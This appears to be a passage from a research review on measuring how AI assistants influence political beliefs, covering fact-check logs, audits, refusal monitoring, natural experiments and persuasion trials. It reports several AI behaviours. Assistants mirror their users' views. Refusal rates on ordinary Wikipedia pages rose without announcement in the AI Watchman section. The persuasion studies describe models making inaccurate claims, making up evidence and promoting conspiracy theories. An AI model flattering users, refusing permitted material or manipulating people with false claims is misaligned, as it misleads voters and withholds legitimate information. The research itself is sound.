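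When Grok and Perplexity rated the same post, they agreed 52.6% of the time, and in 13.6% of cases one rated the claim true and the other false. On a sample of 100 posts, Grok agreed with human fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%, but the fact-checkers agreed with one another only 64.0% of the time. The versions of Grok that programmers can access directly came closer to the human rate, so the rating a person received depended on where they asked as well as which company's model they used.

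None of this shows what anyone believed. A person who tags Grok may be curious or may want support for an argument, and both kinds of user can type the same words. In Verasight's poll, 8% of adults said they use chatbots to gather information to win an argument.

Logs are also weaker evidence of exposure than they seem. Bobek and colleagues found that the median Grok reply had only 44 views and no likes, so most replies reached few people besides the person who asked. They also report that 76.8% of users asked Grok only once, but that figure comes from a sample, which misses most of a frequent user's questions. If everybody asked Grok ten times and the researchers captured one exchange in twenty, about 79% of the users in their data would appear exactly once. The true share of one-time users could therefore be much lower than 76.8%.

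*@Grok Is This True?*, by Renault and colleagues, reports a separate experiment with 1,592 Americans that tested whether the replies change beliefs. Seeing an AI fact-check made participants' beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks have in other studies. Republicans and Democrats responded differently to a check when they knew it came from Grok, but not when they knew it came from Perplexity.

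The experiment measured how fact-checks affect belief, which the logs cannot show, but applying its result to the logs assumes that people on X respond as the participants did. Researchers showed the participants fact-checks, whereas people on X choose which posts to question and may already have decided that a post is false. The response to Grok's name is also partisan, so the same reply can affect readers differently. Multiplying 1.67 million requests by the average effect in the experiment would therefore not give the number of beliefs that Grok and Perplexity corrected.

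### Testing whether answers are accurate

In an audit, researchers send an assistant a fixed set of questions and score its replies, without needing any users. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) tested ChatGPT and Google's AI search on the kinds of questions voters ask, such as how to register and who is running for governor, and checked each factual claim against official state sources. In autumn 2025, 8.2% of ChatGPT's responses and 6.9% of Google's contained an error. In a second round in January and February 2026, none of the 402 responses contained an error.

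When a test finds no errors in n independent answers, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n. At least 79 of Google's responses in the second round were only lists of links, which leaves at most 323 written answers. The true error rate on these questions could therefore be about 1%. It could be higher on other questions, or in the 47 states that the second round did not cover. On the eve of the November midterms, McQue (2026) reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that chatbots were still getting voting facts wrong and recommending candidates.

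An answer can also mislead without containing a false statement. ChatGPT's lists of candidates for governor were incomplete 88.9% of the time, mostly because new candidates kept entering the race in Arizona. A voter who relies on such a list may never consider someone it leaves out. But some voters will already know the missing candidate, and others will see the full list on the ballot, so how much a list omits does not determine how much it affects votes.

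### Testing whether answers are slanted

Measuring political slant is harder because there is no official answer to check against. In *Large Language Models are often politically extreme*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) compared models with people whose politics are known. They told 31 models to pretend to be members of the House of Representatives and vote on 495 bills from the 2023–24 Congress. In the same way, they had the models decide 59 Supreme Court cases and answer 46 policy questions from a survey of 60,000 voters. A statistical method then placed models and people on a common scale, with those who gave similar answers close together.

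Whether the models looked moderate or left-wing depended on the comparison group and the dimension measured. On the main dimension that divides the parties in Congress, the models fell between Democrats and Republicans. On a second dimension, concerning civil rights and social justice, the median model was more liberal than 86% of congressional Democrats. Compared with ordinary voters, most models resembled strong Democrats.

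A model's average position can also hide strong positions on particular issues. Mistral Nemo gave strongly liberal answers on healthcare, immigration and abortion, but strongly conservative ones on gun control and policing. A researcher who expected it to move users to the left on every issue would look for the wrong effect on gun control and policing.

Aldahoul and colleagues point out that a model's views and its influence "need not move together". A slanted answer has an effect only if someone asks about the topic, does not already agree, finds the answer convincing, and would have read something different elsewhere. An audit tests only the answer, and that answer may differ from the ones people receive, because an assistant can mirror its user's views and auditors usually don't express any.

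Aldahoul and colleagues measured influence separately, in an experiment with 1,500 people. For each policy question, some participants could first consult a model the researchers had chosen for its extreme views on that topic. These participants were about 5 percentage points more likely than the others to give the answer the model would have given, a net change of about one answer in twenty.

The conversations also show that an audit can differ greatly from ordinary use. Two-thirds of the participants' messages requested information, and only 3.5% asked for the chatbot's own position, which is what the auditors had asked for. A model that votes like a strong Democrat when told to choose might still give a balanced summary to someone who asks how a policy works. A model might also refuse to take sides but present facts from only one side. Auditors who want to predict influence should therefore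 score answers to the questions people actually ask.

### Why one audit is not enough

An audit describes an assistant on the day of the test, and that description can quickly go out of date. Google changed its search results in the middle of a study by States United. Until the end of January 2026, Google's answers to the researchers' election questions averaged about 225 words. From around 2 February, many contained only a nine-word introduction and a list of links. The written answers came back on some days and then disappeared again. Before the change, 55.6% of the answers mentioned the state's official election website, but none of the links-only responses did.

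When States United asked Google's AI to explain the change, the answer listed several reasons, including accuracy and making AI search more profitable. A model's account of its developer's motives is weak evidence, because it may just be plausible text.

Metaxa and Engler argue that researchers should therefore monitor assistants continuously. They give four reasons:

- Answers are dynamic. They vary by chance, and they also change when a company updates the model, its standing instructions or the web sources it searches.
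- Answers are ephemeral. A search summary disappears when the user closes the page, and nobody can later recover what an assistant would have told people last month if nobody asked it then.
- Models are embedded in larger products. Filters and other software can alter a question or block an answer, so the same model may behave differently in two apps.
- Answers are personalised. Many assistants now store information about their users and draw on it in later conversations.

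The second reason matters most for measuring belief. If polls show that opinion on a referendum moved sharply in March, a researcher who starts work in June can look up March's newspapers but not the answers chatbots gave that month. Only a record made at the time can show whether the answers changed before opinion did.

*Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system, AI Watchman, built by Metaxa and colleagues. The system measures refusals, not slant. About every two weeks, it asks each model to repeat the text of 3,121 Wikipedia pages on 421 social and political topics and records which ones the model refuses. In September 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 refused 1.2% of the pages and the older GPT-4.1 refused 3.9%. The Chinese model DeepSeek refused about 2.5% overall but 31% of the pages on subjects that China censors.

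The system also detected sudden changes that OpenAI had not announced. Between 18 August and 1 September 2025, during the war in Gaza, GPT-4.1's refusal rate on Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%, while GPT-5's did not rise. In the following days, GPT-5's refusal rate on abortion rose from 0% to 20% as Texas legislators passed a bill against mailing abortion medication. Metaxa and Engler report that the rate was back to normal a week later.

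Such percentages can come from very few pages. The rise on abortion came from two, "History of abortion" and "Medical abortion". Because a model's responses can vary by chance, Dai and colleagues sent several pages 100 times each to GPT-4.1, whose refusals on abortion had also risen. It refused "History of abortion" every time and never refused an unrelated page about skilled workers. But it refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, although it had not refused that page in the regular runs, so a single run can give the wrong impression of a borderline page. Dai and colleagues concluded that refusals on abortion probably did increase, but could only speculate about the reason. The coincidence with the Texas bill does not establish that OpenAI was responding to it.

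Metaxa and Engler recommend repeating each prompt 15 to 25 times. With 20 repeats, one round of AI Watchman would need over 62,000 requests per model. A round without repeats takes about ten days, so researchers would have to pay for much more computing or follow fewer topics.

AI Watchman's test would differ from ordinary use however often it was repeated. It asks chatbots to recite encyclopaedia pages, which hardly anyone does, and it sends its requests through the developer interface (API), with no memory of earlier conversations. Researchers could learn what personalised assistants tell people only if volunteers shared their own conversations. To learn whether those answers affect beliefs, they would also need to survey the same volunteers, or a public that received the answers, at matching dates.

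### Borrowed words and moving polls

Some researchers look for an assistant's influence in the way people write and speak. ChatGPT is known for overusing certain words, such as "delve". If "delve" became twice as common in podcasts after ChatGPT's release, and its synonyms did not, this would be reasonable evidence that people had picked it up from the chatbot, either directly or through other people.

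If speakers started saying "delve" more often, that would be weak evidence that they had picked up opinions from AI assistants. The word is as useful in an argument for rent control as in one against it. People absorb vocabulary without noticing, whereas a political view has to compete with what they already think. Some speakers may also be reading from a script that an assistant wrote or polished, in which case the word doesn't show a change in their own language.

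Politically loaded terms are more informative, since people who say "undocumented migrants" tend to hold different views on immigration from people who say "illegal immigrants". But this link dates from a time when people mostly chose their own words. If assistants make one term standard, people on both sides may start to use it, and it would no longer be a reliable proxy for their views.

The same difficulty affects studies of online arguments. Metaxa and Engler cite an analysis of the largest political forum on Reddit, which found that ideological divisions grew after ChatGPT's release while posts became less toxic and less hostile to the other side. Researchers can't tell from the text alone whether the posters became calmer or some of them began having ChatGPT write their posts, which made the language more polite.

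Opinion polls measure belief more directly than any of these proxies, but AI can contaminate them too. Suppose that half the public supports a policy and nobody changes their mind, but fake respondents controlled by an AI model now make up 5% of an online poll. If 80% of them answer in favour, measured support rises from 50% to 51.5%, and public opinion appears to have moved towards the answer the model usually gave.

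## Launches, bans and model changes as natural experiments

Usage surveys, chat logs and audits all lack a comparison group of people who did not receive the assistant's answers. Occasionally a government or company creates one by accident. For example, a regulator might block an assistant in one country on privacy grounds while people across the border keep access. This is a natural experiment, an event outside the researcher's control that changes exposure for some people and not others, for reasons unrelated to their beliefs.

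### Difference-in-differences

Suppose an assistant launches in one region of a country but not another. Pollsters measure average support for rent control in both regions, on a 100-point scale, just before the launch and a year later.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region with the assistant | 52 | 58 | +6 |
| Region without it | 46 | 50 | +4 |

Comparing the two regions after the launch gives a gap of 8 points, but 6 of those points were there beforehand. Comparing the first region with its own past gives 6 points, but support also rose by 4 points where nobody had the assistant, perhaps because rents went up everywhere. The method called difference-in-differences subtracts one change from the other:

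(58 − 52) − (50 − 46) = 2

The estimated effect is 2 points, which is correct only if support in the first region would also have risen by 4 points without the assistant. Economists call this assumption parallel trends. The regions may start at different levels, as long as support would have changed by the same amount in both. If rents were climbing faster in the first region and support there would have reached 59 anyway, the assistant's true effect is −1 point.

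Researchers cannot test this assumption directly, so they look at earlier polls. If opinion in the two regions moved together for years before the launch, it would more plausibly have continued to do so without the launch. Even then, an election or a factory closure in one region at the time of the launch could bias the comparison.

The answer also depends on how the researcher defines "together". Support in the second region rose by 4 points, which is 8.7% of its starting level. If support in the first region would otherwise have risen by the same percentage, to 56.5, the effect is 1.5 points. The choice of definition matters more when the groups start far apart.

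### What television revealed about propaganda

Some of the firmest evidence that slanted media change votes comes from the uneven spread of television channels. The conservative channel Fox News began broadcasting in October 1996, and by November 2000 cable companies in about a fifth of American towns carried it. *The Fox News Effect* (DellaVigna and Kaplan, 2007) compared voting in 9,256 towns. Which towns had the channel seemed to be largely a matter of chance, after adjusting for differences between the towns and their cable systems. Between 1996 and 2000, the Republican share of the presidential vote rose by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more in towns with Fox News than in towns without it.

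Most surveys would miss an effect that small. DellaVigna and Kaplan used official results, which count every voter, so they could detect it and estimate the channel's effect on a town fairly precisely. The effect on a viewer was very uncertain because they had poor data on who had watched. Depending on how they measured the audience, the same result implied that the channel had persuaded anywhere from 3% to 28% of its viewers to vote Republican.

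In north-eastern Ukraine, some homes could receive Russian television from across the border, depending partly on terrain and distance from the transmitter. *Electoral Effects of Biased Media* (Peisakhin and Rozenas, 2018) compared places that could receive the signal with similar places that could not, using detailed results from the 2014 elections and an original survey. Unlike the Fox News study, it compared places at one point in time, so it relied on reception being close to random rather than on parallel trends. Russian television substantially increased the vote for pro-Russian parties and candidates. The effect was largest among people who already leaned towards Russia, while strongly pro-Western voters showed little effect or even the opposite one. The broadcasts therefore pushed some Ukrainians further apart as well as moving the average.

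Both studies had official vote counts for neighbouring places whose exposure differed for a long time. Neighbouring places rarely differ this way in their exposure to AI assistants, because a company usually launches an assistant across a whole country on the same day.

### The ban on RT and Sputnik

On 2 March 2022, six days after Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the European Union banned the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik. *Censorship in Democracy* (Caesmann, Grigoletto and Gschwent, 2026) examined how pro-Russia posting on Twitter changed, comparing users in five EU countries (Austria, France, Germany, Ireland and Italy) with users in Britain and Switzerland, where people could still read both outlets on the platform. An AI model, GPT-4o-mini, labelled 677,780 tweets about the war as pro-Russia, neutral or anti-Russia.

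After the ban, EU users posted 13.6% fewer pro-Russia tweets than they would have if their posting had followed the same trend as that of users outside the EU. The average EU user had been posting about 0.2 such tweets a day, so the drop was roughly one tweet per person every five weeks.

During those weeks, the invasion also brought refugees to the EU and hardened public feeling towards Russia, which could have reduced pro-Russia posting without any ban. The researchers therefore added a third comparison, between "connected" users, who had interacted with RT or Sputnik before the ban or with somebody who had, and unconnected users. If the ban caused the decline in posting, the decline should be steeper among connected users, and this difference should appear only inside the EU. This "triple difference" removes anything that affected all EU users equally. The ban led connected EU users to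 post 21.7% fewer pro-Russia tweets, or about 0.11 fewer a day from a starting level of 0.50.

Several checks support this result. The groups' posting was not diverging in the days before the ban, the analysis found no effect for a pretend ban five days earlier, and anti-Russia content did not change. But the data begin only eight days before the ban, which is a short time for establishing parallel trends, and war broke out during those days. When the researchers left out France, which had the most connected users, the estimated decline shrank to about 10% and was no longer statistically significant. The comparison group may also have changed. Outside the EU, mentions of the two outlets rose by about a third after the ban. If connected users there responded by posting more pro-Russia content, part of the measured difference comes from that increase rather than a decline in the EU.

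The study measured posting, not belief. Almost all of the decline came from tweets that did not mention RT or Sputnik, and EU users' tweets also overlapped less with the topics the outlets were pushing each day. Caesmann and colleagues infer that other users had relied on the outlets for material. Someone who blames NATO for the war may still do so but post less about it, either because there is no new article to paraphrase or for fear that the authorities will punish ordinary users next. The data also exclude people who read RT but never posted about the war.

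The researchers did survey 900 people in Germany, France and Italy in 2025, but about their opinions of the EU rather than of the war. They told half of them about the ban, and this half rated the EU's commitment to free speech and independent media about 0.09 standard deviations lower, a difference significant only at the 10% level.

### How the findings changed between drafts

Earlier drafts of the same study reached different conclusions. The 2024 version of *Censorship in Democracy* (Caesmann, Goldzycher and colleagues) used only English-language tweets and scored each by whether it resembled the posts of Russian or Ukrainian officials. The 2025 version (Caesmann, Grigoletto and Gschwent) switched to a new sample and to labels from an AI model.

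| | June 2024 | September 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets | 775,616 | 677,780 | 677,780 |
| Main estimate | Average slant down 63.1% among users who had interacted with the outlets | 10.9% fewer pro-Russia tweets per day on which a user was active | 21.7% fewer pro-Russia tweets among connected users, 13.6% fewer among all EU users |
| Did other accounts fill the gap? | Possibly | No sign of it | No sign of it |

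The 63.1% and 21.7% figures are not directly comparable, because the first is a change in how pro-Russian the average tweet sounded and the second is a change in the number of pro-Russia tweets. Even in the 2024 draft, the most pro-Russian quarter of those users moved by only 0.15 standard deviations. The 2025 and 2026 versions both measure the change in the number of pro-Russia tweets on active days, and their estimates are close (10.9% and 11.0%).

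The conclusions changed more than the numbers between versions. The 2024 draft reported that the effect faded within days and that the most active pro-Russia accounts might have posted more to compensate. In the 2026 version, posting stayed lower on most days for two weeks, and regular pro-Russia posters cut their output by 14.5%. The 2025 draft reported that pro-Russia tweets covered fewer topics after the ban, but the 2026 version found no such change.

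All three versions covered the same ban, but they differed in the choice of tweets, the scoring method and the definition of an affected user. Researchers who study an AI assistant this way will face similar choices, and can reduce the room for doubt by publishing those choices before looking at the results.

### Italy's month without ChatGPT

OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy on 31 March 2023, four months after its public launch. The country's data protection authority had found that the service broke privacy law. OpenAI restored access on 28 April, after adding age checks and letting people object to the use of their data for training. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023) point out in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* that the regulator had given no warning and was not responding to ChatGPT's economic effects. The timing was also unrelated to Italians' political views.

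Bertomeu and colleagues found that during the ban, the share prices of Italian companies whose work ChatGPT could do or assist fell about 9% relative to those of less exposed companies, after a comparison with similar firms elsewhere in Europe. Prices did not rebound in the two months after ChatGPT returned, so investors may have been reacting to the prospect of further regulation as well as to the loss of the tool. *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, a later paper by Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, provides more direct evidence that people had stopped using AI. Analysts based in Italy produced less text that looked AI-generated and made fewer earnings forecasts than foreign analysts who covered the same companies.

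Three papers on computer programmers disagree about the ban's effect, although all of them used activity on GitHub, a site where developers store and share code:

| Paper | Period after the ban began | Comparison countries | Main result for Italian developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023 | Five business days | Austria, France | Software releases fell by about half for two business days, then recovered |
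| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 | Four business days | Austria, France, Spain | No overall effect on output, but less experienced developers did more |
| Bonabi and colleagues, 2025 | Eight weeks, including four after access returned | France, Portugal | Productivity fell by 6.4% |

*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) reported that the ChatGPT ban roughly halved the share of affected developers who released software on a typical day, but this was a drop of only 1.2 percentage points from 2.4%. The decline appeared only among developers who listed an employer or other organisation, and the paper's broader measures of output did not change significantly. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which used a larger sample of more than 36,000 developers, replaced the earlier paper and its conclusion.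 It found that newer users were about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two business days without ChatGPT, perhaps because they no longer lost time to its mistakes.

*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) found nearly the opposite for beginners, who gained the most productivity from access to ChatGPT in its data. The paper argues that four days is too short to judge software projects, which go through repeated rounds of coding, testing and feedback. This is a reasonable explanation for the difference, but the papers also used different comparison countries and counted different activities as output. Researchers would probably have even more trouble agreeing about beliefs than about code, which GitHub records automatically.

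Many Italians also tried to get around the ban. On the first working day, Google searches about virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a computer appear to be in another country, were 52 points above their expected level on an index with a maximum of 100. Over the week, the number of people connecting through hard-to-block entry points to Tor, a network that hides users' locations, rose by about 9%. Anyone who kept using ChatGPT would make the ban's measured effect smaller, though neither figure shows how many people did. If losing the assistant changed people's views by 5 points, but 40% of users kept access through a VPN, the average change among Italian users would be only 3 points.

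### What a study of beliefs in Italy would have needed

None of these papers measured beliefs. Measuring them would have required asking the same questions in Italy and a comparison country before 31 March and again in late April. The ban was a surprise, so the first round could only have come from a survey already running for another reason, like the YouGov panel that made it possible to study the Russian posts of 2016.

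The survey would also have had to record who used ChatGPT before the ban. Suppose one Italian in ten did, and losing it for a month shifted these users' answers by 0.05 standard deviations. The national average would then shift by only 0.005. Even if the researchers interviewed the same people twice and their answers had a correlation of 0.8 between rounds, they would need about 250,000 people in each country to detect this reliably. If they interviewed only users, they would need about 2,500 in each country.

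Someone whom ChatGPT persuaded in February would not necessarily change back during the ban in April, so the study would have estimated the effect of one month less of use, not the effect of having the assistant at all. The ban itself could also have changed some opinions. Italians who lost a tool they liked may have become more hostile to privacy regulators, regardless of what ChatGPT had told them.

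### Reddit before and after ChatGPT

ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022 left no obvious comparison group, because people in most countries could sign up immediately. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues, 2026) uses the previous year as the comparison instead. Drawing on 6.9 million posts and comments from r/politics, Reddit's largest political forum, the study measures how comments changed between the three months before the launch and the three months after. It then subtracts the change over the same months a year earlier to remove ordinary seasonal patterns.

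The researchers scored political slant from −1 (liberal) to +1 (conservative) by looking for phrases that one party had used more often than the other in Congress in 2021, such as "gun violence" for Democrats and "illegal immigrants" for Republicans. After ChatGPT's launch, comments by liberal-leaning authors moved about 0.003 to the left and those by conservative-leaning authors about 0.003 to the right.

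This is 0.15% of the length of the scale. Wang and colleagues still call the shift substantial, because it is enough to move a typical partisan comment into the most extreme 30% on its side. So small a shift can do this if most comments score very close to zero. The average comment has only 34 words and is likely to contain few of the phrases that distinguish the parties in Congress.

Comments also became slightly less hostile. The hostility score fell by about 0.004 from an average of 0.504. The toxicity score, which estimates the share of readers who would find a comment toxic, fell by about 0.002 from an average of 0.173. Both declines are around 1%.

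The analysis relies on a parallel-trends assumption that, without ChatGPT, comments would have changed from autumn to winter in 2022 as they had in 2021. The US midterm elections on 8 November 2022 could violate this assumption, because there were no national elections in 2021. Wang and colleagues repeated the analysis with pretend launch dates three weeks, six months and a year earlier, and found no polarisation. These tests make it less likely that the elections or a longer trend explain the result. They cannot rule out effects of events after the launch, such as a congressional committee's decision in December to refer Donald Trump for prosecution.

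Even if ChatGPT caused the shift, users' beliefs may not have changed. Suppose that after the launch, liberal-leaning users had ChatGPT write 10% of their comments, and that these comments scored 0.03 further left than what the users would have written themselves. Their average score would move left by 0.003 without anybody changing their mind. Wang and colleagues state that their results concern content on the platform, not users' underlying beliefs.

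Several of their findings fit this explanation. The shift was about four times as large among occasional commenters as among the most active ones, and the occasional commenters' writing also became longer and more predictable, as AI-written text tends to be. Replies that looked AI-assisted sided with the post they were answering more than other replies did. A chatbot that mirrors whatever the user pastes into it would produce this pattern, and since people on the forum often reply to their own side, this would make comments more partisan.

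The evidence about which comments involved AI is weak, however. The detector gave the average comment only a 28.6% probability of being written by a human, although most of the period studied came before ChatGPT existed, so it can at best rank comments by how machine-like they look. The researchers labelled the lowest-scoring 30% as AI-assisted, a share they chose rather than estimated. Some of the comments labelled human may have been written by ChatGPT, which weakens the claim that people who wrote their own comments also became politer, perhaps by adapting to a calmer forum.

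To tell whether the commenters' beliefs changed or only their writing, researchers would have to survey them before and after they began using an assistant. They would also need to survey people who only read the forum, since a politer but more partisan discussion might influence those readers whether or not an assistant wrote the comments.

### Which future events could show an effect on belief

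Outages, default settings, staggered launches and sudden changes in a model's answers could all create comparison groups, but some meet the conditions for a study of belief better than others.

| Event | Is the timing unrelated to opinion? | Does exposure change for long enough? | Are there belief data from before and after? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outage | Usually | No, often only hours | Rarely, because most surveys take days |
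| New default setting | Often, but the people who receive it may be unusual | Yes, if people leave it on | Yes, but surveys seldom record the setting |
| Staggered launch | Partly, since law, language and market size affect the order | Yes, often months | Yes, in countries with regular surveys |
| Sudden change in answers | Only if the news did not prompt it | Sometimes | Only if a survey records which assistant people use |

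Outages are the least promising natural experiments for measuring persuasion. Users can wait or open a rival assistant, and a few hours without answers will hardly change a long-held opinion. An outage on the evening before an election might matter more, but heavy demand that evening could also have caused it. Outages are better suited to studying what people do without an assistant. If visits to search engines and news sites rise when a popular assistant fails, this suggests that the assistant normally replaces those sources, at least for urgent questions.

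A new default setting changes what people see without requiring them to choose it. A phone maker might switch on an assistant in a software update, or a search engine might start showing AI summaries to everyone in a country. If the update works only on recent phones, the people who get it will be richer than those who do not, and their opinions may already be changing differently. An arbitrary cut-off is more useful. If a company switches on a feature only for accounts opened after 1 June, people who joined in late May and early June should be much alike. Researchers would need the company to tell them who had the feature, because many people cannot say whether they read AI summaries.

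Of these natural experiments, staggered launches are most like the gradual spread of Fox News across US cable systems. For example, Google released its Bard chatbot in the EU on 13 July 2023, months after its first release elsewhere. National surveys that repeat the same questions every year could provide the data on beliefs. But Europeans could already use ChatGPT, so comparing countries with and without Bard would measure the effect of adding a second assistant. The comparison would also involve only a few countries, each with its own politics.

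When an assistant launches in different countries on different dates, researchers have to compare each country that gets it with countries that do not yet have it. Suppose that an assistant reaches country A in January and country B in July, and that it moves opinion up by one point in every six months of use. Between July and December, opinion rises by one point in both countries, so a researcher who uses A as the comparison for B would find no effect.

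A sudden change in one model's answers avoids some of these problems, because people keep using the same product and may not notice the change. GPT-4.1's refusals about Israel's global image jumped while GPT-5's did not, so in principle researchers could compare the two models' users, but news of the war in Gaza could have affected both GPT-4.1 and its users. A change caused by an engineering mistake, on a subject nobody is arguing about that week, would be much better evidence. Some changes also last only days, and most users won't ask about the subject in that time.

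Researchers could prepare for such a change by surveying the same people every month, asking which assistant they use, and keeping a dated archive of each assistant's answers. When one assistant's answers on a single subject shifted, researchers could apply the triple difference from the RT study, comparing users of that assistant with users of others, before with after, and the affected subject with unaffected ones. If only that assistant's users changed their views, and only on that subject, there would be few explanations other than the new answers.

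## What experiments with single conversations have found

In an experiment, researchers randomly assign who talks to an assistant and how it behaves, so they don't have to wait for a launch or ban to change people's access. Three of the largest experiments on AI and political opinion had more than 110,000 participants in total, and all three tested assistants that the researchers had told to persuade. Far fewer people have taken part in trials of ordinary use, which accounts for most conversations with assistants.

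### How a standard trial works

Most participants belong to an online panel, such as Prolific, that pays people to take surveys. They first rate how much they agree with a political statement, usually on a scale from 0 to 100. Software then randomly gives them either the conversation under study or a comparison task, such as chatting with an assistant about travel. After about ten minutes they rate the same statement again, and some researchers contact them weeks or months later to ask once more. The estimated effect is:

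effect = average final rating with the conversation − average final rating with the comparison task

Comparing the two groups is more reliable than subtracting each group's first rating from its final one. People may change an answer just from thinking about the question twice, but both groups answer twice, so the comparison removes this effect. Adjusting for the first rating still makes the estimate more precise. If first and final ratings have a correlation of 0.8, this adjustment cuts the number of participants needed by almost two-thirds.

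A 10-point effect on such a scale means that the average rating is 10 points higher, not that 10% of people switched sides. Some studies instead report the share of people who support a policy or candidate, and those figures cannot be compared directly with average ratings.

### Assistants told to persuade

In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults discuss one of 707 political positions with one of 19 models. The researchers told each model which side to argue, then compared the opinions of people who had talked to it with those of people who had no persuasive conversation. GPT-4o moved opinions by about 9 points and the larger GPT-4.5 by about 10.5.

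Much of this effect did not depend on conversation. People who only read a 200-word argument by GPT-4o moved by 6.1 points, about two-thirds as much as those who talked to it. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. There is good evidence that AI-written arguments change opinions, but less agreement about how much conversation adds to the effect.

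Giving models personal information about participants, such as the reasons for their views, increased persuasion by only 0.4 points. A tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model added 1.6 points. Two versions of GPT-4o, presumably of equal size but with different tuning, differed by 3.5 points. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, instructions and training would move people by 15.9 points on average, and people who disagreed at the start by 26.1 points.

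*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) describes trials run before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. Each participant talked to a model that favoured one of the two leading candidates. The researchers compared people who had talked to opposing models and had no neutral comparison group. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that more than 2,300 Americans took part and that a conversation raised support for the favoured candidate by 2 to 3 points out of 100. Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion* gives the other samples as about 1,500 Canadians and 2,100 Poles.

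Participants also said how they would vote if the election were held that day. The share choosing Kamala Harris was 3.1 percentage points higher among Americans who had talked to the pro-Harris model than among those who had talked to the pro-Trump model. The equivalent gaps were 8.4 points for Mark Carney and 9.8 for Pierre Poilievre in Canada, and 9.5 for Rafał Trzaskowski and 6.3 for Karol Nawrocki in Poland.

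These gaps combine the effects of the two opposing models. The share choosing Harris rose by 2.1 points after a conversation with the pro-Harris model. The rest of the 3.1-point gap presumably comes from people whom the pro-Trump model moved away from Harris. The 2.1-point figure is therefore the better estimate of what a party would gain from its own chatbot if its rival had none.

Americans' views may have shifted less because they already knew a lot about Harris and Trump. In a related trial about a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, the effects reached double digits on the 100-point scale.

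### Comparisons with advertisements and human persuaders

Vargiu and Nai estimate that political advertising realistically changes vote choice by less than one percentage point. That estimate comes from different studies with different participants, so Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested a video and four chatbots in the same survey. The issue was whether immigrants without legal status should qualify for the lower college fees that states charge their residents. The 30-to-60-second video raised the share in favour by 13.5 percentage points compared with an unrelated video. The chatbots raised it by 20.3 points.

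The chatbot group was given much more argument to read, since the chatbots typically wrote over 600 words. The result shows that a full conversation persuaded people more than a full advertisement, but not that chatbots persuade more per minute. Across the two experiments, which tested seven models with 19,145 participants, Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok was generally the least.

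*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared recent models with people who typed their arguments live. The control group chatted with GPT-4o about a neutral topic.

| Persuaders | Experience or preparation | Effect, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary survey workers | None | 4.7 |
| 19 professional canvassers | Typically about 10,000 past conversations | 6.9 |
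| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | Three hours of practice | 7.2 |
| 56 elite debaters | Chose the issues and researched them for eight hours | 8.3 |
| 43 of those debaters, after coaching | Practised against the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 |
| AI models | Instructed to provide information | About 12.9 |

The models' advantage seems to come from how much they can write. They averaged 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited a model to replies of human length at human speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The result applies to typed conversations in which the other person reads long replies, and does not show that a model would be more persuasive than a canvasser speaking to someone in person.

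### Persuasion and accuracy

Of the eight instructions tested in the *Science* study, the one to use facts and evidence worked best, raising the average effect from 8.3 points to 10.6. Conversations with more checkable claims were also more persuasive. But only 62% of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate with that instruction, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive combinations, 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

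The falsehoods do not appear to have persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make up evidence, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. A model that has to supply many facts may run out of true ones.

The instruction also does not work for every model. Chen and colleagues found that the same wording made Claude somewhat more persuasive but cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 percentage points to 11.0. Earlier results may not apply to a new model, so researchers have to test it to find out how persuasive it is.

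Readers are poor at spotting inaccurate claims. In the comparison with human persuaders, participants' impression that their partner had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate. In the election trials, models arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than models arguing for left-leaning ones, though all had instructions to stick to facts.

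In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had a model argue for or against it. An ordinary version of GPT-4o raised belief by 11.9 points on a 100-point scale when it argued for the theory and lowered belief by 12.9 points when it argued against. Both figures compare belief before and after the conversation, because the study had no control group that went without a persuasive conversation.

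When the researchers told the model to use only accurate arguments, it still lowered belief in the conspiracy theories by 11.0 points but raised it by only 4.6. This is compatible with the finding that made-up evidence adds nothing to persuasion. Both sides of most policy debates can cite true facts, but 91% of the conspiracy theories were false, so the model had few accurate arguments to make for them.

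After a second conversation that corrected the false claims, participants believed the conspiracy theories less than they had at the start. A newer model, GPT-5.2, refused almost every request to promote a conspiracy theory, so developers can prevent some of this persuasion.

### How long the effects last

Participants in the *Science* study retained between 36% and 42% of the original effect a month after talking to GPT-4o. Vargiu and Nai report that about a third of the effect remained after a month in the election trials.

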